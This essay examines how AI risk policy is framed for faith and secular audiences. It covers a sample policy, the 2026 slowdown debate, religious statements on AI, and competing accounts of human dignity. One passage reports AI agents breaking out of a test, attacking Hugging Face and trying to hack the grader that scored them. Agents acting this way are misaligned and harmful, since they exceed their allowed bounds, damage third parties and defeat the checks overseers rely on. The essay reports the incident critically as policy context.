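# Religious and Moral Framings of AI Risk Policy for Faith and Secular Audiences

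## The policy demands, and why advocates take them to faith communities

Religious and moral framings of AI risk policy are arguments for or against rules on AI, expressed in the language a particular community already uses for right and wrong. An advocate might tell a senator's office that a bill will reduce cyberattacks, a Catholic diocese that it protects the dignity of work, and a civil-liberties group that it stops firms from blaming software to avoid responsibility. The practice has grown quickly since 2023. Denominations have passed resolutions on AI, Pope Leo XIV has written an encyclical on AI (a teaching letter for the whole Catholic Church), campaign groups have sought religious signatories, and AI companies have invited clergy to talk. Advocates are ultimately asking a community to back a policy, so a pastor, imam or rabbi who is asked to sign a statement does best to start with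 the policy itself.

### The harms in question

"AI risk" covers all the harms that AI policy tries to prevent. Some come from ordinary use, as when employers replace staff, chatbots reach children, or screening software turns people down for jobs or services on grounds that nobody has checked. A 2025 letter from the US Catholic bishops to congressional leaders dealt mostly with harms of this kind. Blaze Media's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the bishops asked for human oversight of employment decisions and weapons systems, protection for children online, and public accountability when government uses AI. They also worried about the water and power that data centers consume.

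Misuse differs in that a person intends the harm and AI makes it easier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names cyberattacks and bioterrorism as the main cases. A few months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had described cyber risk as already present and biological risk as next.

Loss of control is the harm that outsiders find hardest to picture. It means that AI systems pursue something their makers did not ask for, and the makers cannot stop or correct them. For years advocates could point mainly to laboratory demonstrations and thought experiments. Then in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of the bounds of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei says the agents went after targets unrelated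 to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he forecasts that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. People can reasonably doubt that forecast.

### Accountability and the sample policy

Accountability means being able to say who must explain an AI system's decision, correct it and make up for the harm. In Blaze Media's example of software that sorts job applications, putting a manager's name on a decision changes nothing if the manager cannot explain why the software rejected a qualified applicant. Someone has to be able to see what the system did and reverse it. Policy proposals try to ensure this with several tools.

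In outside testing, people who do not work for a system's developer test it. The version companies were discussing in late 2026 goes further than a one-off test. Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators" with ongoing, employee-like access, who would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to the idea and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt it too.

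Incident reporting requires a company to tell someone outside the company when a system goes seriously wrong. Most of its value comes from reports of near misses, as in aviation. The Hugging Face attack injured no one, so a rule triggered only by injuries would not have required a report.

Liability determines who pays for a harm, which is complicated with AI because the harm can involve the company that trained the model, a second company that built a product on it, and an employer or school that used the product. Naming a responsible person is a separate step that gives the injured party someone who has to explain what happened, and a policy can easily include one and leave out the other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, none of which is liability: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI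 that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced development. A company chief has an obvious reason to prefer inspections to lawsuits, and a congregation comparing proposals should check whether they include liability.

A short composite of these demands, invented as a worked example, can stand in for the many real proposals:

Advocates want developers of the most capable AI to allow outside testing, report serious incidents, name who is responsible for harm, and not build AI that nobody can control.

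| Clause of the sample policy | Bears on present harms | Bears on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Admit outside testers | Yes: testers can look for danger to children, bias, help with cyberattacks | Yes: testers can look for deception and attempts to evade oversight |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes, chiefly through near misses |
| Name who answers for harm | Yes, this is its main purpose | Weakly: compensation means little after a catastrophe |
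| Do not build what nobody can control | Hardly | Yes, this is its whole purpose |

The policy has gaps that matter to religious audiences. It binds the makers of the most capable systems, so it only indirectly affects an employer who uses a bad hiring tool. It does nothing for workers who lose their jobs, and it protects children only if testers think to check for harms to them. An advocate who opens a meeting with job loss and child safety, then hands out this text, is offering a policy that does little to address those worries.

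The last clause also differs from the other three because it draws a red line, meaning a use or kind of AI that a group says must never be built or allowed. It most resembles an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at most cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and the public supports it. The letter has over 50,000 signatories, by the Center for AI Safety's count. The clause does not specify who decides that nobody can control a system, or on what evidence. Many people could accept the first three clauses and reject the fourth. A Wall Street Journal column reprinted in Mint describes Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who preached that "AI wants to be God" but agrees with President Trump that America should not slow down and let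 China get ahead.

### The slowdown debate of September 2026

The demands reached a wide public in the autumn of 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies had published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). On September 12 Amodei called for a slowdown, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Two days later President Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference and put him on speakerphone. Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and suggested that political opponents or China were behind it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. On September 16 the US Catholic bishops announced an AI task force, and more than a dozen of them went to Congress to ask for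 safeguards, Angelus News reports. Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that he planned to encourage AI and not rein it in. By then, close to 1,400 employees had signed the July letter (Christian, 2026, *Experts*). Yet at the end of the month Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it falls short of the "must" in the sample policy.

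Both camps have a financial stake in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and tells investors about a $30 trillion market. He doubts that the industry should police itself. OpenAI made a similar point in June, when it said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules and "accountability mechanisms" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nvidia has gained more than any other company from the construction of AI data centers, and its shares fell 3.4 percent on the day of the call.

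Setting aside the interests of the people who make them, the arguments for speed count against some clauses of the sample policy but not others. Huang said that predictions of disaster have no basis in science. *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* (Raj, 2026) reports that a former Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Huang's objection has some force against that estimate, since nobody can test it, but none against the July attack. The China argument is a serious objection to halting development, but it is hard to see how reporting an incident or naming who is responsible for harm would give China the lead. Trump also said that data centers make states wealthy. Even if they do, somebody still has to answer when an AI system injures a person in one of those states.

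### Religious statements since 2023

Religious bodies had been issuing statements on AI well before that September. The main ones are:

- **June 2023:** The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the US, passed a resolution on AI and emerging technologies.
- **January 2024:** Pope Francis devoted his World Day of Peace message to AI and asked for a binding international treaty.
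- **July 2024:** Leaders of several Asian religions signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge with Vatican backing, in Hiroshima.
- **January 2025:** The Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note comparing artificial and human intelligence.
- **May 2025:** US evangelical leaders sent President Trump an open letter on AI.
- **2025:** The US Catholic bishops sent congressional leaders their letter on work, weapons, children and government use of AI.
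- **May 25, 2026:** Pope Leo XIV presented the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*.
- **May 26, 2026:** Elder Gerrit W. Gong, a Latter-day Saint apostle, called in Athens for AI as morally good as it is powerful, in Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith* (2026).
- **June 2026:** Southern Baptist leaders issued guidance for ministers who use AI, reports Waggoner (2026), in *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings with AI in Christian Ministry*.
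- **Autumn 2026:** The National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI, Mint reports.
- **September 16, 2026:** The bishops announced their task force, in USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- **October 17, 2026:** Gong proposed a public test of AI models' moral reasoning, in Church News' *Elder Gong proposes a new test for AI* (2026).
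- **November 2026:** The bishops ruled out investing in companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity, according to WFTV's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*.

Christian bodies dominate the list, partly because many of them have a central office that can issue a statement. Most Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist communities have no single body of that kind. The subjects vary. The Southern Baptist guidance of 2026 is about ministers using AI, and Gong's proposed test is about the moral grounding of models and how fairly they treat religion. The Catholic documents of 2025 and 2026 come closest to the sample policy because they ask governments to regulate. Some large bodies have yet to take a position on AI. The National Council of Churches, which brings together 37 US denominations, approved four statements in October 2026, on religious freedom,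 the death penalty, Cuba and voting. AI was the subject of a breakfast roundtable and of a larger meeting planned for early 2027, according to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026).

### Frame, moral vocabulary and translation

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some reasons and values stand out over others. For example, if an advocate presents the third clause of the sample policy, "name who answers for harm", as consumer protection, the audience thinks about compensation. If the advocate presents the same clause as a question about work, the audience thinks about the applicant whom a machine turned down and the manager who could not say why.

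A moral vocabulary is the stock of concepts, texts and stories that a community uses to say what is right and wrong. For questions about work, Catholics can draw on *Laborem exercens*, a 1981 encyclical. In it John Paul II wrote that machines normally help workers, but can turn against them by pushing them out of their jobs or leaving them with no responsibility. Translation restates a policy and its reasons in such a vocabulary. A translation of the third clause might read: "When software rejects an applicant and no one can say why, it has taken responsibility away from the people whose work was to judge. The company that made it should have to name a person who answers for that." A Catholic reader can check the first sentence against the encyclical and the second against the policy. The translation does not promise to give the manager's role back, because the clause does not provide for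 that.

Religious frames also arise without anyone planning them. The Wall Street Journal columnist notes that technology companies have described their work in terms Christians recognize, as a creator making a being in its own image that then rebels. Some believers find that unsettling or blasphemous. An advocate who talks to a church about loss of control is therefore addressing people who may already associate AI with that story.

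The nearest evidence on how well outsiders can translate religious principles concerns software, not legislation. *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight theologians who specialize in Catholic social teaching and eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation. Each participant saw six Catholic principles, including solidarity and the dignity of the person, and chose the designs that fitted each one from a set of documented designs for social media and AI. The two groups often chose alike. Where they differed, the theologians understood the principle more broadly, but the engineers had not misread it. The task was fairly easy, since earlier researchers had written the designs with Catholic principles in mind and participants only had to pick from a list. Sixteen interviews can't settle much, but the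 result fits what one would expect of a campaign writer working from a summary of someone else's tradition, who will probably avoid glaring errors but miss some of the breadth.

### Who translates, and what they want from it

Campaign groups want reach, and a denomination has members, buildings and a weekly meeting. The National Council of Churches alone counts about 30 million people in 100,000 congregations. The Future of Life Institute, which also funds religious projects on AI, can gather signatures online, but a bishop's signature adds moral authority. Politicians are interested because churchgoers vote, and AI had become a polarizing issue by the autumn of 2026. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told the same columnist that churches are good at giving people a way to press for their vision of the common good, especially in places like the Midwest.

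Denominations explain AI to their members and moral teaching to lawmakers and engineers. Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, who chairs the US bishops' task force, told his colleagues that the Church has over 2,000 years of wisdom on the human person that Silicon Valley cannot engineer. The bishops hope to use that authority to shape laws and improve companies' conduct, and their new investment rules add some financial pressure. They are also still listening to parishes. Catholic Standard's *'A tool in human hands'* describes a roundtable, released on November 29, in which four bishops passed on what people in their dioceses had told them about AI.

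Think tanks and foundations convene meetings, and their aims can differ from the campaigners'. The American Security Foundation sponsored the Athens summit. Its executive director, Meredith Potter, said the goal was to rally the leaders of the world's 6 billion people of faith so that AI makers reflect the positive impact of religion and ethics in their systems. A religious leader could fully support that goal without having a view on outside testers.

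Companies want trust, and perhaps some real advice. Conwill and colleagues list meetings between Anthropic and Protestant leaders, and a roundtable where Anthropic and OpenAI met with Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint leaders. The companies also supply much of the technical briefing religious leaders rely on. "We don't know much," Cantú said of bishops and technology in a bishops' conference video. "But we're learning quickly." On September 16, about seven experts from four technology companies spent two and a half hours with roughly 30 bishops, under a rule that keeps Cantú from disclosing who said what. More than a dozen of the bishops went to Capitol Hill afterward.

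## Choosing what "human dignity" means

Nearly every religious statement on AI appeals to human dignity, and so do many secular ones. The US Catholic bishops' new investment rules also depend on it, so whoever manages that money has to decide when a company's AI has failed to safeguard human dignity, which the phrase alone doesn't settle. Human dignity is the worth of a person that others must respect. People who accept this definition still disagree about where that worth comes from, whether anyone can lose it and what respecting it requires, so a bishop, a rabbi and a human rights lawyer can sign the same statement and commit themselves to different things.

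Three invented cases help tell the meanings apart. Software that decides claims for a welfare agency refuses a woman housing support, and her caseworker cannot say why. A company sells a chatbot that acts as a friend to nine-year-olds, and earns more the longer they talk to it. A developer builds an AI system so capable, and so hard to correct, that neither the developer nor any government could stop it. Most people would object to all three, but their objections would depend on dignity to very different degrees.

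### Four senses in Catholic teaching

Paragraphs 50 to 53 of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), distinguish moral, social, existential and ontological dignity. The distinction comes from *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration that the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith worked on for five years, partly to clear up confusion about the word "dignity".

Ontological dignity is the worth a person has simply by existing, because God wills, creates and loves that person. Nobody can lose it, not even a murderer, which is why the Dicastery counts the death penalty as a violation. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so somebody who does great evil can lose it. Social dignity concerns living conditions. To call the life of a family without the bare minimum "undignified" is to judge their situation, not the family. Existential dignity concerns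 how people experience their own lives. Someone with plenty of money may still have no peace or hope, and illness, addiction or a violent home can make people feel that their lives are undignified.

Much writing about AI shifts between these meanings of dignity. "AI will strip us of our dignity" could be true of social or existential dignity, but a Catholic has to reject it as a claim about ontological dignity, which no machine can remove. The woman in the welfare case keeps her ontological dignity whatever the software does. Her social dignity suffers if she ends up on the street, but it may not suffer much if she has savings and a sister with a spare room, even though the caseworker still can't explain the refusal. The concept of social dignity therefore helps identify the consequences of a bad decision but is a poor test of whether the procedure was bad.

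Existential dignity fits the companion chatbot better, at least for a lonely child who becomes lonelier. Moral dignity applies instead to the caseworker who shrugs, the executives who market to lonely children, and the engineers who go ahead with a system they can't stop. On the Catholic view, they are acting beneath their own dignity. Statements on AI usually concentrate on the victims and leave this out, though a parish with engineers among its members could make some use of it.

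Ontological dignity is the strongest of the four claims and the hardest to use in a policy argument. Since nothing can damage it, nobody can show that a particular system has damaged it. The Dicastery holds that some situations contradict this dignity even though they cannot destroy it, so an advocate has to show that the case at hand is one of them. The Dicastery also applies the concept to abortion and euthanasia, and objects to people who invoke dignity to justify a growing number of new rights. A secular group that borrows the Vatican's definition for an AI campaign will have readers who know these other positions.

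### The image of God

Catholic teaching bases ontological dignity on the image of God, the biblical idea that God made people in his own likeness (Genesis 1:26-27). Jews and other Christians read the same verses, but they have never fully agreed, among themselves or with each other, on what the likeness is.

One answer ties dignity to reason. The human rights lawyer Christopher McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, traces how Thomas Aquinas and later the Renaissance humanists treated reason as one of God's most important gifts and linked dignity to its use. In his 1486 oration on dignity, Pico della Mirandola described God's gift as the power to become whatever one chooses. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, by contrast, holds that the "image" of God does not refer to the soul or its intellectual abilities. In its account, man and woman,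 equal and loving each other, represent God in the world and have the task of caring for it. Leo XIV emphasizes relationship in paragraph 48 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he describes God as a communion of persons and says that people find their true selves by giving themselves to others.

The choice affects which objections to AI follow. If dignity lies in relationships, the companion chatbot is wrong because a child gives trust and affection to something that has no self to give back, at an age when the child should be learning to do this with people. That objection holds even if the chatbot is polite and the child enjoys it. If dignity lies in caring for the world, the uncontrollable system is the clearest wrong, because people would be handing over a task that God gave them. The reading based on reason is the least helpful of the three, because it gives no particular ground for objecting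 to any of the cases and causes problems once machines seem to reason.

A preacher discussing the refused benefit would do better to draw on the prophets. The Dicastery cites Isaiah's "woe" to those who write oppressive decrees that turn the needy away from justice (10:1-2), which is close to what happened to the woman with the housing claim.

This notion has limits as common ground. Catholics add that God became human in Christ and that people have an eternal destiny with God. Jews who affirm the verse in Genesis don't accept that God became human, and an atheist doesn't accept the verse at all. The Dicastery maintains that reason alone can recognize human dignity, so in its view nonbelievers can reach the same conclusion, but they will need another route to it.

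### Kant on dignity and price

Immanuel Kant supplied the version that secular writers cite most. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he contrasts dignity with price. Something of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can make up for the loss of a person. He grounds dignity in autonomy, a rational being's capacity to live by moral laws it gives itself. The rule that one must treat people as ends, and never merely as means, belongs to the same set of ideas. McCrudden warns that scholars dispute what Kant meant by dignity, and that the popular version has narrowed to letting people choose their own destiny.

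Kant's contrast between dignity and price is more useful than the popular version. Suppose the welfare agency knows that its software wrongly refuses one claim in twenty, and keeps it because handling a few appeals costs less than paying caseworkers. The agency has weighed the wrongly refused claimants against a sum of money and judged them worth less. A Kantian can object to that even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, although the objection gets weaker if the agency explains its refusals and corrects mistakes promptly.

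The chatbot company uses a child's affection to sell time. That looks like a clear case of treating someone as a means, but Kant bases dignity on autonomy, which a nine-year-old has only in part. Kantians usually answer that adults must protect the child's future autonomy. The developer of the uncontrollable system risks other people's lives for its own project without asking them. A Kantian can object to this without an exact probability of disaster, which nobody has. But drivers and airlines also impose risks on strangers, so the objection has to rest on the size of the risk and the lack of any way to undo it.

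### Dignity in human rights texts

Ireland's constitution of 1937 already mentioned the dignity of the individual, but the United Nations Charter of 1945 and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 made the word "dignity" central to discussions of human rights. According to McCrudden, John Humphrey's first draft of the Declaration did not contain the word. René Cassin added it when he redrafted the text, though Humphrey thought it contributed nothing. When the South African delegate questioned the term, Eleanor Roosevelt answered that it was there to explain why human beings have rights. The Dutch delegate regretted that the Declaration did not mention man's divine origin.

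The drafters avoided such disagreements by leaving the foundation open. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who worked on the question for UNESCO, advised delegates to agree on practices, such as a ban on torture, and to set aside the reasons torture is wrong. Everyone could then read their own theory into "dignity." McCrudden calls the word a placeholder that was full of content, but different content for different people.

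People can sometimes enforce legal dignity, which is a great advantage over the other meanings. The Universal Declaration mentions dignity five times, twice in its articles on social and economic rights (22 and 23), and the woman who lost her housing support can appeal to the idea that a state owes its people a decent existence. The companion chatbot case is harder because human rights texts mainly bind governments, so the complaint has to be that the state failed to protect the child from a company. For the uncontrollable system, the right to life matters far more than any article on dignity.

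### Dignity as equal high rank

In ancient Rome, *dignitas* mostly meant status. A consul had it because of his office, and a slave had none. The Dicastery treats this as an early stage that Christian thought outgrew. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, thinks the old idea survives in the modern one. On his account, societies kept the high rank of nobles and gave it to everybody: "dignity as nobility for the common man."

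Waldron explains that a rank comes with a bundle of rights and powers. He compares human dignity with the dignity of a judge. The law forbids contempt of court, and Poland's constitution requires that judges' pay befit their office. Both rules protect a judge's dignity, but the office is mainly a role with powers and responsibilities. In the same way, the ban on degrading treatment is only one consequence of human dignity. He suggests that it requires that even a prisoner be able to appear before others with a modicum of self-control and self-possession.

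This is probably the best account of what goes wrong in the welfare case. An eighteenth-century official who turned down a duke would have had to give him a reason and would have expected questions. If everyone now holds that rank, the woman can also demand a reason from someone with the power to change the decision, even if the refusal was correct. The sample policy's clause requiring developers to name who answers for harm rests on much the same idea, although it covers the software's maker and not the agency. Rank also gives a reason to fear the uncontrollable system apart from the danger to life, because if such a system ran human affairs, everyone would live under an authority that answered to no one. Rank helps little in explaining the chatbot case, since children already live under other people's authority without any loss of dignity.

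One weakness of treating dignity as a rank is that somebody has to grant it. Waldron cites Hannah Arendt's argument that the freeborn men of Athens treated each other as political equals because that made a certain kind of community possible, not because they believed they really were equal. He says human dignity in law might be similar, though he notes that many philosophers believe a moral dignity underlies it. The Dicastery rejects any such account because people who confer dignity can also withdraw it.

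### Kavod ha-briyot and karama

Besides the image of God, Jewish law has the concept of *kavod ha-briyot*, roughly "the honor of created beings," which the rabbis apply to people. In the Talmud (Berakhot 19b), they teach that it is great enough to override a Torah prohibition, but they then narrow this sharply, so that in practice it mostly overrides rules they made themselves. A man who finds that his clothes mix wool and linen, which the Torah forbids, must take them off even in the marketplace. But the rabbis relaxed some Sabbath restrictions on carrying so that people could keep themselves clean in the lavatory.

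*Kavod ha-briyot* is usually used to suspend a rule that would humiliate someone. It bears directly on automated decisions because it depends on a person who sees the humiliation coming and has the authority to bend the rule, and an agency whose staff can't overrule their software has no such person. It has little force against the companion chatbot unless the product shames the child. For the uncontrollable system, a rabbi would more naturally turn to the duty to save life, which overrides nearly every other commandment.

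The Islamic idea of *karama*, Arabic for honor or dignity, rests mainly on Qur'an 17:70, where God says that he has honored the children of Adam, carried them over land and sea, provided good things for them, and preferred them to many of those he created. The verse covers all of Adam's descendants, and many modern Muslim writers base a universal human dignity on it. In 49:13, the most honored in God's sight are the most righteous. Together, the verses support a dignity that God gives to everyone and a further honor that people earn, which is close to the Catholic distinction between ontological and moral dignity.

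Classical jurists did not draw equal legal protection from this. Scholars of the Hanafi school, one of the main Sunni schools of law, generally held that a person's life and property were inviolable because the person was human. Many other jurists made this protection depend on being Muslim or being covered by a treaty. An advocate who writes that Islam teaches equal dignity is taking a side in an old argument, even if most Muslims today would take the same side.

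*Karama* includes God's provision, so it supports the woman's claim to shelter. The Qur'an also describes humanity as God's deputy on earth (2:30), and a Muslim can argue from that verse that people may not give this role to a machine. The most natural Islamic argument about the child concerns the duties of parents and guardians, with *karama* playing a lesser part.

### The cases side by side

| Meaning of dignity | Refused benefit | Companion chatbot | Uncontrollable system |
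|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Yes, if she loses the means to live decently | Hardly | Yes, if it wrecks living conditions |
| Existential | Partly: a refusal can leave her without hope | Yes, if the child ends up lonelier | Partly: people may feel that their own efforts are pointless |
| Ontological, as the image of God | Yes: the prophets condemn decrees that shut out the poor | Yes: the child loves something that cannot love back | Yes: people abandon a task God gave them |
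| Kant | Yes, if the agency trades wrong refusals for savings | Yes: the company uses the child's affection to earn money | Yes: the developer stakes other people's lives without asking |
| Human rights texts | Yes: the state owes her a decent existence | Indirectly: the state must protect the child | Indirectly, through the right to life |
| Equal high rank | Yes: she can demand a reason and a hearing | Hardly | Yes, if the system ends up ruling people |
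| *Kavod ha-briyot* | Yes, if nobody can waive a humiliating rule | Only if it shames the child | Hardly: the duty to save life does the work |
| *Karama* | Yes: God's provision is for everyone | Partly, through the duties of guardians | Yes: people may not give away their role as God's deputies |

The table leaves out moral dignity, a standard by which the people responsible act wrongly in all three cases. Several of the entries are judgment calls, but the overall pattern is less doubtful. The refused benefit violates dignity on every account, though sometimes only under a condition, while the uncontrollable system violates it in scattered and sometimes strained ways. This makes sense because people mainly fear that such a system will cause their death or the loss of everything they have, and nobody needs a theory of dignity to object to that. Campaigners who care most about the last clause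 of the sample policy can expect the word "dignity" to help them least there.

### Whether the word is empty

If "dignity" can mean eight or nine things, it may not mean much. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003) that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either vague restatements of more precise notions, namely respect for persons and their autonomy, or mere slogans. Her editorial suggests testing an argument by deleting the word and seeing whether the argument loses anything.

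Five years later the psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, took up her case against *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a volume from President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. He found contradictions throughout the volume, such as the claims that slavery is wrong because it takes away people's dignity and that nothing can take dignity away. It also described dignity both as something only the excellent achieve and as something everybody has in full. Pinker argued that dignity is relative, since ideas of what is undignified vary with time and place, and that people happily trade it for other goods, as when they have a colonoscopy. He added that it can do harm, because dictators demand respect for their dignity and regimes have punished people for insulting a leader or a creed. He also worried that appeals to dignity let third parties condemn what other people freely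 choose to do with their own bodies.

Arthur Schopenhauer made the same complaint in an essay published in 1840. He called human dignity "the shibboleth of all perplexed and empty-headed moralists" and said they used Kant's phrase to hide that their ethics had no real basis.

The charge of contradiction is the easiest to answer. Waldron, who quotes Pinker on this point, compares dignity with freedom. A person can be free by status and still be in chains, and that status is the reason they ought to be released. Likewise, "dignity" can name both a rank that everybody has and the demand that others respect it. The Catholic distinction between ontological and social dignity answers the charge in the same way.

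Pinker's colonoscopy example is about composure, or how dignified somebody looks. Waldron does think that bearing is part of dignity, but a patient in an open-backed hospital smock has not given up any rank, let alone the image of God. Pinker himself says that respect for the person is what ultimately matters, and a defender of dignity could reply that the word meant this all along. It is debatable whether that reply rescues the concept or concedes Macklin's point. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the replies to Macklin, concludes that some of her critics misread her and attacked a claim she hadn't made.

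McCrudden provides both the best evidence against the word and the best defense of it. He shows that judges have cited dignity when they struck down restrictions on abortion in the United States, when they considered a ban on dwarf-throwing in France, and when they overturned laws against sodomy in South Africa. Beyond a basic core, he concludes, courts share little understanding of what dignity requires, and the word tends to increase their discretion. But he does find a core, and it has three parts:

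1. Every human being has intrinsic worth, merely by being human.
2. Others must recognize that worth, and some kinds of treatment are incompatible with it.
3. The state exists for the sake of the individual, and not the other way around.

These claims are minimal, but they have some content, because people have denied each of them. Racist doctrines contradict the first, and theories that treat the individual as merely part of the nation contradict the third. The core also has some bearing on AI. An agency violates the third claim if it designs a benefits system only around its budget and gives claimants no way to get mistakes corrected. But the core isn't enough to choose between policies. "AI must respect human dignity" is compatible with the whole sample policy, and also with Jensen Huang's view that development should go faster, since he could say that cures for disease respect dignity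 too.

Macklin's test can also be reversed to ask how well autonomy works without dignity. According to the Catholic magazine Commonweal, the theologian Paul Griffiths replied to Pinker that autonomy is no more straightforward than the concept he wanted to replace. But autonomy works very well in the case of the uncontrollable system. Pinker reports Macklin's principle as the rule that no human has the right to impinge on the life, body or freedom of another. A developer who gambles with everybody's lives breaks that rule, so a secular advocate can leave "dignity" out of the argument without weakening it.

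The companion chatbot is the harder test because the child chose to talk to it, perhaps with the parents' agreement. Someone who follows Macklin or Pinker would ask whether there is evidence that it harms the child, and would support a ban if there were. Someone who starts from the image of God thinks the simulated friendship is wrong even without measurable harm. Pinker thinks a free society shouldn't enforce judgments of this sort, while the believer thinks they are the reason to have a concept of dignity. Writing "dignity" into a statement doesn't settle that disagreement, and a drafter who doesn't mention it only postpones it.

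### Whether an AI system could have dignity

An advocate's definition of dignity also determines, often without the advocate noticing, whether a machine could have it. Most secular accounts tie dignity to something people can do. Cicero thought people surpass cattle because study and reflection develop the human mind. Kant attributed dignity to all rational beings, human or not. The Universal Declaration describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience."

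If dignity comes from having a certain capacity, then any human who lacks that capacity does not have dignity, and any machine that has it does. The exclusion of some humans troubled people long before AI. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith lists unborn children, older people who depend on others, and people with mental disabilities among those who would be left out. Machine dignity used to be a subject for science fiction, but AI systems now produce a good deal that looks, from the outside, like study and reflection.

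Defenders of the capacity view can argue that dignity requires a moral will or the ability to feel, not just the ability to solve problems. Macklin's principle, in Pinker's summary, rests on a minimum capacity "to suffer, prosper, reason, and choose," which all humans supposedly share. In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV denies that AI has experience or conscience. If he is right, present machines fail this stricter test. But his claim is about what AI systems are like. Philosophers disagree about how to check it, and Anthropic has discussed AI consciousness with religious leaders. Even if the claim is true of the systems of 2026, it might be false of later ones.

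The other main option is to ground dignity in what God has done. For the Dicastery, dignity comes before any recognition by others, and the only condition for having it is being human. *A.I., the Incarnation and the true source of human dignity* (America Magazine editors, 2026) describes dignity through a story in which God's action gives humanity an origin and a destination that no machine shares. On this view a newborn and a person in a coma have full dignity, and a machine has none, however clever it is. This conclusion doesn't depend on paragraph 99 either, because an AI system that had experiences would still lack the dignity of a human being.

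Secular groups can easily miss this difference when they quote the encyclical. A Catholic has two independent reasons to deny that AI has dignity, one theological and one factual. Someone who accepts the conclusion without the theology has only the factual reason, and should be ready to defend it.

The religious view also has a weakness, because without God, species membership looks like an arbitrary place to draw the line. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued for decades that preferring one's own species for its own sake resembles racism. The Dicastery answers with an old definition of the person as an "individual substance of a rational nature." Under this definition, a human in a coma is still a person because humans are a rational kind of being. A skeptic might then ask whether engineers could build something of a rational kind. The definition gives some grounds for doubt, because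 it also requires an individual, and a program that runs as ten thousand identical copies is hard to count as one. That reply applies to today's systems, but perhaps not to every possible one.

Denying that a being has dignity does not mean that people may do what they like to it. The Dicastery reserves dignity for humans but insists that other creatures have a value of their own. A machine is a human product and does not fit neatly among God's creatures, but a Catholic who came to believe that an AI system could suffer would still have reasons to object to cruelty toward it. Pinker gives a reason that doesn't depend on the machine's inner life. He notes that people who see others degraded find it easier to join in. A child who learns to torment a chatbot friend may become a little readier to torment a real one, though Pinker would rightly ask for evidence of that before anyone wrote it into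 law.

If dignity is a rank that communities confer, a legislature could in principle confer some of it on AI systems, much as the law already treats companies as persons for some purposes. This is a practical danger for the sample policy, because a developer could blame the system for a harm, and the system has no money to compensate anyone. The liability clause should therefore require a human being or a company with assets to answer for harm, which works whether or not machines have any standing.

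Anyone who takes Kant literally and thinks a future AI might be a rational being has a further problem with the policy. Outside testers would be deceiving such a being to see how it behaves, and its makers would be rewriting its character to suit themselves. But the same person has an unusually good reason to support the clause against building systems nobody can control. If such a system were built, people would have to either live at its mercy or force it to obey, and forcing it to obey might itself be wrong on Kant's terms.

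## Stating the case in Catholic social teaching

People as different as the US bishops and Jensen Huang can endorse human dignity, so a Catholic who wants to argue for one AI policy over another needs more specific principles. Catholic social teaching is the body of principles on work, property, government and war that popes have developed since 1891, when Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum* about the condition of factory workers. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on that letter's 135th anniversary. He retraces the tradition and then applies it to the ethics of AI, the future of work, truth, and what Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* calls the "growing culture of power".

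### How a doctrine becomes a demand

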